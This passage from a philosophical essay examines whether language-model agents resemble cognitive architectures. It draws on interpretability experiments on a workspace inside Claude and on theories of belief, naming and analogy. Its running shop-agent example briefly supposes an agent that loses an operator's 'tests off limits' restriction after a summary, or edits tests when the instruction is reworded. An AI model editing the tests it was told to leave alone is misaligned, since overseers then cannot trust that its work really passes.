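The same method can test broadcast, because if the J-space makes a concept available to many processes, a single swap should change the answers to many different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. It worked best with countries and poorly with numbers, perhaps because the model does some arithmetic outside the J-space or represents numbers in a way the lens can't read.

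The J-space can also contain a plan. Given a first line of verse ending in "night", the model would have ended the next with "the coming fight". After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the J-space, it wrote "the morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned ending had been influencing the wording before it.

### What the model can do without it

In global workspace theory, routine processes run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 has a similar division. They gave it a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question.

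| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

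The results were similar across eight passages. The model evidently also has information about the language outside the J-space, and uses that to write Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every kind of task, including those the swap didn't affect. Seeing a concept in the lens therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

Other information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. When the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. A swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines.

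The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen kinds of task while removing the ten most active word patterns at every token across a band of layers. They spared any word among the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer. Even with the widest band of layers, the model did about as well as usual on multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, picking the odd one out, and judging sentiment and grammar. It did much worse on two-step questions, analogies, translation, summaries, trivia, decoding ciphers and writing sonnets, falling well below the normal level of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

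The boundary between automatic and flexible tasks doesn't always fall where a psychologist would expect. The experiments impaired trivia recall but not performance on multiple-choice exam questions, even though recalling trivia might seem more automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined for language models as independence from the J-space. That would make the term precise, but the division would then be a matter of definition rather than an experimental finding. The prediction that flexible tasks need the J-space is informative only if researchers can say beforehand which tasks are flexible, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they often can't.

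On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space patterns hurt the model's performance far more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out its working. Suppose three boxes contain 12 pens each and someone takes 7. To answer immediately, the model has to compute 36 in its middle layers and keep it available while later layers subtract 7. If it first writes "3 × 12 = 36", the text holds the intermediate result that the J-space would otherwise have to hold, and only the subtraction remains.

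The experiment's design may exaggerate this difference. When the model is about to write 36, that number is among its most likely next tokens, so the researchers would have left it alone. They would not have spared the intermediate results of a model that answered at once in this way. The explanation is still plausible because it fits earlier evidence that models do better when they can store intermediate results as text.

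### Three replies

Dehaene and Naccache consider the study a landmark, but in their first draft they objected that it had not shown ignition, and proposed testing whether contents enter the J-space suddenly as the evidence for them grows. Gurnee and colleagues added a similar experiment, in which they blended the codes for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation changed in proportion to the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed close to the code for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This resembles ignition, though Dehaene and Naccache remain unsure whether the limits on the J-space are like those on the human workspace.

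They also point out that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops between regions, while a forward pass runs in one direction. This difference may matter less than it seems, because successive layers can carry out successive steps and every token the model writes becomes input for the next. Their objection about lasting memory is stronger, because a conversation doesn't change the network's connections, which leaves the model with no episodic memory and probably no sense of its own continuity.

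An agent's scaffold supplies part of what is missing here through its stored notes and its loop. Dehaene and Naccache's comparison considers Claude without a scaffold, so it somewhat understates what a complete agent can do. But the agent still has to read its past as text, and it has no body to give it a continuous point of view, which they also consider important.

In an experiment on inhibition inspired by their suggestions, the model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name another country. The model apparently needs an internal representation of a word to avoid saying it. This is more direct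 evidence of executive control inside the network than a score on a Stroop task would be.

Butlin and his co-authors accept less. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

- Some of the model's representations are especially accessible for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects.
- That stream has the structure of a global workspace, including modules that receive everything in it.

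Butlin and his co-authors think the study strongly supports the first claim. For the second, they find suggestive evidence in the limited capacity of the J-space and in the way earlier contents affect later ones. Some attention components also seem to specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the top 1 per cent of these, the model's success rate at reporting a concept planted in its activations fell from 54 to 9 per cent. But Butlin and his co-authors note that the lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's output, so their wide effects are partly to be expected. For the third claim, the study offers no evidence of separate modules, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

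The swaps seem to show that a small part of the activation has a special role in reasoning, which matters most for understanding agents. Whether to call that part a "global workspace" depends on how much of the brain's organisation the term implies.

Butlin and his co-authors think the results should modestly raise our estimate of the chance that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. When the researchers removed J-space patterns, Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of how a person feels on opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space therefore appears to support writing about experience in general, which makes this result weaker evidence about Claude's own experience than it might seem.

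The third reply is by Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. With two colleagues, he repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. They reproduced most of the multilingual results and, less strongly, the basic effects on verbal report and on holding a concept in mind. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model.

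The two-step questions matter most for the comparison with reasoning. In Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. If the patterns for France and Paris are closely related, a model may get from champagne to Paris without France as an intermediate step. The wider evidence convinces him that models have some internal store for intermediate results, but he takes no firm position on whether it resembles a global workspace. Until someone reproduces the spider experiment in other models, the best evidence for internal two-step reasoning comes from Claude.

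### What this leaves to the scaffold

Many descriptions of agents assign automatic processing to the model and flexible processing to the scaffold. The experiments on Claude count strongly against that division. Without an agent loop, notes file or controller, the model still handled some tasks through a small set of widely usable concepts and others without them. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-space in a version of the model trained only to predict text, not yet as an assistant. A scaffold can add to a model's flexible processing but is not the only source of it.

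The same results weaken the idea that a single forward pass is purely System 1. When asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has, Claude first identifies the animal as a spider, then uses that intermediate result to find the number of legs, without writing anything down. This chain is short compared with the reasoning traces of current models, and it has to finish within a fixed number of layers.

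In the shop example, the prompt keeps information available for a long time but filters out little of it. The J-space is highly selective and exists only while the network is running. When the model edits `pricing.py`, it presumably connects the wrong total with the condition `quantity > 10` through a few concepts active in its middle layers. The scaffold saves only what the model then writes, so the next call starts without the rest.

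This suggests that such an agent, with its J-space patterns removed, could probably still copy file names and write valid code. It would have more trouble finding the faulty condition from a failed test, unless it wrote out each step of its reasoning and the scaffold kept those steps in the prompt.

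## Whether the comparison shows what kind of system the composite is

Researchers can find out what a part of an agent does by removing it or changing its contents. Some people who call agents cognitive architectures also want to conclude that a system with these parts thinks. This psychological reading of the comparison needs its own argument.

### From the parts to the whole

The simplest such argument has two premises and a conclusion:

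1. The composite of model and scaffold has parts that play the roles of memory, control and association.
2. Anything with such parts, organised in this way, is a cognitive system.
3. The composite is therefore a cognitive system.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed, especially for control, because in a minimal loop the model's output determines almost everything. But suppose the premise is true.

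The second premise depends on what "cognitive system" means. If it means a system built on a cognitive architecture, as Soar programs are, the premise is nearly trivial, because being built on such an architecture more or less means having memory, control and association organised in the right way. The conclusion is then safe, but a programmer who has seen a diagram of the shop's agent learns nothing from it.

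If the term means a system that thinks and intends, the conclusion is much more interesting. It would suggest, for example, that after step 5 the shop's agent intended to leave the tests alone, as well as having "tests off limits" in its prompt. But the second premise then becomes the claim that any suitably connected store, controller and associative part together form a system with intentions, which is what sceptics deny.

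Readers can easily confuse the two meanings of "cognitive system." A reader may agree that an agent is a cognitive system because it has a memory and a planner, and later agree that it has intentions because cognitive systems have them. Each step seems reasonable on its own, but the term has a different meaning in each.

### What a name proves

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized a similar habit among AI researchers, who were giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names wishful mnemonics and thought they misled people about what the programs did, above all the researchers themselves. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post named after McDermott's paper, explains that such names describe what a programmer would like the program to do. McDermott suggested calling the main loop G0034 instead,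 then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that the habit of wishful naming has survived. An IBM executive said the company's Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A DeepMind researcher said AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, "thought" it would win only towards the end of a game. Tests have wishful names too. A program that beats people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation may seem to understand language in general, even if it has only exploited statistical shortcuts in that test. Mitchell accepts that experts often mean such words as shorthand, but thinks the shorthand can still affect how they think about their systems. Names are no better as evidence now, even though current models can do far more than those of 2021.

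Suppose the shop's scaffold has a function called `remember`, which adds a line to the notes file. The name suggests that the agent will recall that line when it needs it. If the function were called `append_line`, a programmer would be more likely to ask whether anything reads the file.

A computer would run McDermott's UNDERSTAND loop the same way if the loop were named G0034. But in a language-model agent, some of the scaffold's labels, such as prompt headings, are part of the model's input, and changing them may change its output. Corrêa and colleagues found that every successful model planned less well when random strings replaced meaningful names. A wishful name can therefore help to produce the behaviour it describes. For example, a list headed "Rules you must never break" might influence the model more than the same list headed "Section 4", though someone would have to run the agent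 to find out.

### What a likeness to Soar can show

An agent's similarity to Soar is a reason to attribute to the agent only what Soar has. Few people think a Soar program solving the water-jug puzzle has a mind, so even a match in every respect would give no reason to think the agent has one.

Newell also proposed Soar as a theory of human thinking, but an agent's resemblance to Soar does not show that the agent resembles people, because the two resemblances may involve different features. Soar may resemble people in turning slow problem solving into quick skill through chunking. The shop's agent resembles Soar in passing information through a central store, but it has nothing like chunking.

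A better reply is that agents have a broad command of language and a great deal of general knowledge, which Soar programs lacked. Perhaps Soar's organisation and a language model together make a mind, even if neither does alone. But this changes the argument, which now depends largely on the model's abilities, and the second premise doesn't mention them.

Another difficulty is that the same model fits several different roles in a mind. Sumers and colleagues describe it as a set of productions, Kambhampati and colleagues as a pseudo System 1, and Buckner as inner speech. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares it to the cerebral cortex because it does most of an agent's cognitive processing. Gurnee and colleagues found something like a global workspace inside it. If one network fits so many descriptions, fitting any one of them is weak evidence about what it is.

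Some of these descriptions conflict. Calling the model System 1 implies that deliberation happens outside it. Comparing the model to the cortex puts deliberation back inside it, because the human cortex includes the prefrontal regions on which executive function depends. In the production-system account, a separate procedure controls the model, whereas in Buckner's proposal the model helps coordinate the rest of the system.

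Other mappings may be compatible because they apply at different levels. A production corresponds to a whole reply, System 1 fits a single forward pass best, and the workspace is in the network's middle layers. One spoken sentence can likewise be a sequence of sounds, an offer in a negotiation and a breach of confidence. So having several mappings is not a problem in itself, as long as each has a stated level and its own evidence.

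People may also infer from the way a model talks that it thinks like a person. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, points out that similar language does not imply a similar cognitive architecture. Capraro is mainly concerned with the reverse mistake, in which people hear a model talk like a person and conclude that people think like models. The comparison with System 1 could encourage this, since someone who learns that a language model is like intuition may assume that human intuition is a kind of text prediction.

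Buckner argues that a model can mimic the verbal signs of a mental faculty without having the faculty. If a user insults a chatbot, it may reply angrily, but once someone deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the anger remains. He makes this point about language models on their own. But if the shop's scaffold saved the insult in its notes file, the agent might be curt with that customer for months. The agent would then have a lasting disposition to treat the customer differently, though whether that amounts to resentment depends on what else resentment requires.

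### Explaining a capacity by simpler ones

The case for the comparison starts from functional analysis, a common kind of explanation. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that psychology mainly tries to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. Functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they combine to produce it. For example, an assembly line can make a complicated product because each station can do a simple task and the tasks happen in the right order.

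The shop's agent can finish a repair whose history is too long for its prompt. This works because the model can summarise the history, the scaffold can replace the history with the summary, and the model can continue from there. None of these abilities is itself the ability to complete a long repair, but together they explain it. The summary functions as a memory in this explanation, which justifies calling it one, just as the heart's function justifies calling it a pump.

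The function of a part depends on which capacity we want to explain. A heart makes a thumping sound, but the sound doesn't help explain how blood circulates. The log on disk functions as a memory when we explain how a new harness recovers after a crash, but not when we explain the repair, if nothing read the log during it.

Almost anything can be divided into parts with capacities, so Cummins also describes what makes an analysis worth having. An analysis explains more if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original, differ from it in kind, and are organised in a complex way. By this standard, the analysis explains fairly well how the agent keeps working after compaction, but not how it traces a wrong total to `quantity > 10`. It attributes the second ability to the model, where it is about as hard to explain as before.

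Cummins also distinguishes finding a way to produce a capacity from finding the way a particular system produces it. For the brain, he describes a gap that goes back to the philosopher Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and seeing parts push one another but nothing that looked like a perception. An agent's scaffold has no such gap, because anyone with access can read its code and logs. The network inside the agent does have one, though tools such as the Jacobian lens have begun to narrow it.

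### Which role a mental word names

Functionalists hold that whatever plays the causal role of a belief is a belief, which is a stronger claim than Cummins needs. *Against Coercion* (2026), a philosophical paper about AI alignment, applies this view to AI. An AI has mental states if its capacities are functionally identical to ours and its internal states play the same causal roles as our mental states. The condition is demanding, and the paper acknowledges a dispute over whether current language models meet it. But if functionalism is true, running on silicon doesn't by itself show that an agent has no mind.

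Functionalism still leaves open which role a state must play to count as a belief or desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare several theories of belief and desire, using the characters from *Generative Agents* as their main example. One character's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character invited everyone in the town, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

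| Theory | What a belief requires | Do these characters have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act and think as if something were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as the behaviour of a rational believer | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same tendencies, and tendencies to have certain experiences | Borderline, if they have no experiences |
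| Representationalism | An internal representation with the right content and effects | Yes: the sentences in their memory |
| David Lewis's functionalism | A state that fills the role common-sense psychology gives to belief | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that fills the role scientific psychology finds in people | Perhaps not |

Most of these theories favour the psychological reading, and only wide dispositionalism makes belief depend on experience. But the verdict under Lewis's theory relies partly on the designers' intention that the stored sentences work as beliefs and desires do. This is close to the mistake McDermott described, because a designer's purpose isn't evidence of what a part does when it runs.

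In the common-sense view, an intention should last until the person acts on it or gives it up, rule out conflicting options, and make the person look for another method if the first fails. In the shop example, the line "tests off limits" might have all these effects. But a careless summary could delete it, and the agent would then drop the restriction without anything like a change of mind.

Lewis's functionalism differs most from psychofunctionalism over systems like these. A prompt might count as a memory under Lewis's functionalism but not under psychofunctionalism, which could require a memory to have human limits. Critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic for this reason, since it could imply that intelligent aliens have no beliefs just because their minds work differently from ours.

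In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, a similar bias in research on language models. This is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a different method from people. A network with a general method of addition can add even if no person uses that method, but one that relies on a table of memorised sums can't, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Millière and Rathkopf recommend using human abilities as a guide to what to look for, without requiring a system to resemble humans in order to have a mind. They also warn against the opposite error of projecting human faculties onto whatever researchers find inside a network.

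Their argument is strongest for abilities such as addition, where everyone agrees on what counts as success. People don't agree on what it takes to intend to leave a test alone. If an unusual mechanism gave the agent an "intention" that vanished whenever someone rephrased the summary, the difference in mechanism would matter.

Experiments may eventually help, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns that there is little evidence on how memory, tools and the ability to act affect the answers to questions such as whether a system understands language. It also treats a model's reports about itself as weak evidence, so asking the shop's agent what it intended would tell us little.

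### What makes an analogy informative

If the comparison leads people to correct predictions, it can be useful even while the psychological reading is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes analogical arguments as inferring a further similarity between two systems from accepted ones. Such inferences are usually uncertain and vary in strength.

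In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse considered the comparison of a gas to a collection of moving billiard balls. She called what the two share, such as motion and collisions, the positive analogy. The negative analogy is the known differences, such as the balls' colours, and the neutral analogy is the features nobody has yet assigned to either group. Hesse thought the neutral analogy makes a model useful in research, because it suggests what to investigate next.

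When people first compared a prompt to human working memory, much of the analogy was neutral, meaning that no one yet knew whether the two shared the properties in question. Experiments have since shown that interference between old and new items belongs mostly to the positive analogy, the properties they share, and that small capacity belongs to the negative analogy, the properties they don't. The neutral analogy may still include whether an unrelated second task in the same prompt would harm an agent's logical reasoning more than its quick judgments, as it does in people.

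The psychologist Dedre Gentner's work helps explain which similarities support such predictions. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding between different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Electric current is analogous to flowing water because voltage is related to current much as pressure is related to flow, even though current is not a liquid.

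Gentner's original statement of the theory, *Structure-Mapping* (1983), adds the principle of systematicity, which holds that people interpreting an analogy favour relations that belong to a larger connected system. A pressure difference causes water to flow, and a narrower pipe reduces the flow for a given pressure. These connected facts help someone reason about a circuit far more than the isolated fact that pipes and wires are both long and thin.

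An agent's prompt is text and human working memory is brain activity, but this difference matters little. It matters more that they share a causal chain in which outdated items stay available, compete with current ones and cause errors. Gong's n-back experiment is evidence for this chain in small models, because removing information about the competing letters made their answers more accurate. A diagram with boxes labelled "memory" and "planner" is not evidence for such a chain unless its arrows represent testable causes.

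### Four tests

These arguments suggest four ways to test a psychological description of an agent:

1. Renaming: give each part a neutral name and check whether any prediction disappears.
2. Connections: compare what each part reads, changes and triggers, as well as the parts themselves.
3. Removal: take a part away and check whether the predicted deficit follows.
4. Shared limits: look for limits and errors that both systems have.

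The renaming test combines McDermott's advice with Daniel Dennett's answer to an old problem, which is that some versions of interpretationism seem to imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Dennett's reply that attributing beliefs is justified only when doing so explains a system better than treating the system as a physical object or an artefact. The same standard can apply to a single word. Someone who knew everything about an agent's network could in principle predict its behaviour without psychology, so the test must concern predictions people can actually make. The neutral names belong in the researcher's description, not in the agent's prompt, where they could change the agent's behaviour.

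The second test follows from Gentner's theory, and Fan and Lan use a detailed version of this test. For each mechanism they record, among other things, what triggers it, how long its results last, what happens when it fails and whether experience changes it. Two systems that both have a "memory" might differ in all four respects.

The removal test needs a specific prediction, because removing any useful part usually makes a machine worse. Deleting the shop agent's notes file after the repair should leave the repair intact but make the agent more likely to overlook the second copy of the discount rule next month. If the agent did equally well without the notes, they would not be serving as a memory for that task.

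*Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) shows why a psychological label alone is a poor basis for such predictions. The experiments added two modules, separately and together, to an agent with a fast and a slow controller. One module retrieved memorable past episodes, and the other checked and corrected the agent's actions within set limits. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the memory module alone improved results modestly, the control module alone improved them more, and the two together did best. Reflection without limits made results worse. According to the paper, memories can't help much if the agent keeps carrying out invalid or outdated actions. A builder who knew only that people benefit from memory and reflection would not have predicted this pattern.

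A failure after a removal can also have an irrelevant cause. If the shop agent's instructions still told it to consult the deleted notes, it might search for them unnecessarily. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar uncertainty in research on letter-string analogies. Models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, while another thought the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet.

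The idea behind the fourth test comes from Cummins, who compares two machines that multiply. One multiplies digit by digit and adds the results, as children learn to do at school, and the other uses repeated addition. They always give the same answers but take different amounts of time. If each addition takes a tenth of a second, the second machine needs 1.2 seconds to multiply a number by 12 and 2.4 seconds to multiply it by 24. The first takes about the same time for both, because 12 and 24 each have two digits. Timing is therefore evidence of the method, although it has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

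Cummins then imagines a third machine, which uses the school method but also works out how long repeated addition would take and delays its answers to match. A language model might likewise reproduce a human error without sharing its cause, because its training text includes many human mistakes and descriptions of psychological experiments. Changing something inside the model, as Gong did, gives better evidence than a matching error rate because it can show what produces the error.

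A failure on the fourth test matters more on some theories than on others. For a psychofunctionalist, a missing human limit may show that a state isn't a memory. For Millière and Rathkopf, it shows only that the system works differently from a person.

### An agent, a thermostat, an operating system and a firm

The tests are more informative when applied to several systems, including some that few people would credit with a mind.

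| System | Renaming | Connections | Removal | Shared limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No prediction lost | One simple feedback loop | Only the faults the wiring predicts | None of interest |
| Operating system | No prediction lost | Many, but little association | Specific deficits | Few |
| Firm | Some predictions lost | Many | Specific deficits | Many, because people do the work |
| Shop agent | Depends on the word | The basic loop, but no automatic impasses or chunking | Some specific deficits | Interference, but not small capacity or fading |

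Saying that Newell and Simon's thermostat wants the room to be warm adds no prediction to those we can make from its rules. The rules are more informative, because they show that it will do nothing at 71°F.

A computer's operating system is a harder case. It moves data between memory and disk, and its scheduler determines which program runs next and can interrupt one that has run too long. If the system loses the disk space it uses as extra memory, it runs out of memory sooner but keeps its saved files. It therefore has organised memory and control, and removing one part causes a specific deficit.

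In their review, Fan and Lan compare AIOS, an operating system for agents, with EPIC, an older cognitive architecture in which perception, thought and movement run in parallel under time limits. They consider the two similar in organisation but found no evidence that AIOS borrowed from EPIC. Engineers who must share limited resources among several processes may arrive at similar designs whether or not they are interested in minds.

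An ordinary operating system has little that corresponds to association. A search program that finds files with related wording would add a simple version, giving the computer all three kinds of part in the original argument, but the computer still would not plausibly think or intend. So if the parts are described loosely, the comparison applies to far too many systems. A defender of the second premise could answer that the computer's parts aren't organised in the right way, but would then have to say which organisation is enough.

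A firm with files, employees and a manager is an even closer comparison. If its directors decide to leave the German market, saying that the firm intends to leave lets us predict more than we could by describing the memo in its files that records the decision. For example, the firm will probably look for another buyer if the first sale falls through, even if a new manager has taken over by then. Some philosophers conclude that groups really have intentions, while others regard talk of group intentions as a convenient way to describe the members. A similar dispute may well arise about language-model agents.

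The firm also has human limits, such as employees who quote last year's prices. These mistakes come mostly from the employees, since perfect clerks in the same organisation would not make them. Similarly, interference between old and new values in the shop's agent arises in the network, so it is not evidence that the scaffold works like human executive control.

Some of the agent's errors come from its organisation, such as losing an instruction that a summary leaves out. This is less like human forgetting than like a firm's night shift leaving an incomplete note for the morning shift. Firms often prevent such losses by posting standing rules where every shift can see them, and a scaffold can similarly keep standing instructions outside the text that compaction replaces.

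### Which words the tests support

The four tests give different results for different words when applied to the agent. "Working memory" describes the prompt together with the network that reads it fairly well. Researchers would hardly have thought to use the n-back task or look for interference if they had used the neutral phrase "text sent with every call". The removal test also gives the term some support, since models in the Hangman experiments could rarely keep a secret word consistent without a private text. But some of the term's human associations, such as small capacity and fading, don't carry over to the agent.

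"Episodic memory" suits the log or the notes only if later steps use them. "System 1" is a less suitable name for the whole model, because it suggests that a language model cannot plan without outside help, and reasoning models can. Calling the scaffold of a minimal loop an "executive" fails the renaming test, because "loop" supports the same predictions and is less likely to mislead.

The second premise therefore fails in its stronger sense, unless its defenders add a condition about what the associative part can do, one that a language model might meet but a search program would not. The case for calling an agent a thinker would then rest mainly on the model's ability to reason, with the scaffold helping it keep information and act over a longer time.

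The word "intends" could still be useful. Suppose another program altered one of the shop's tests by accident. An agent that intended to leave the tests as they were might restore the original, or at least report the change, even though the instruction only forbade edits. If no permitted repair worked, it might ask the programmer what to do. It should also keep to the restriction when the summary words it differently. If the agent did all this across many repairs, "intends" would help us predict behaviour that we couldn't predict from the line in the prompt alone. But if rewording the restriction was enough to make the agent edit the tests, the wording of the prompt would explain its behaviour better than an intention would.
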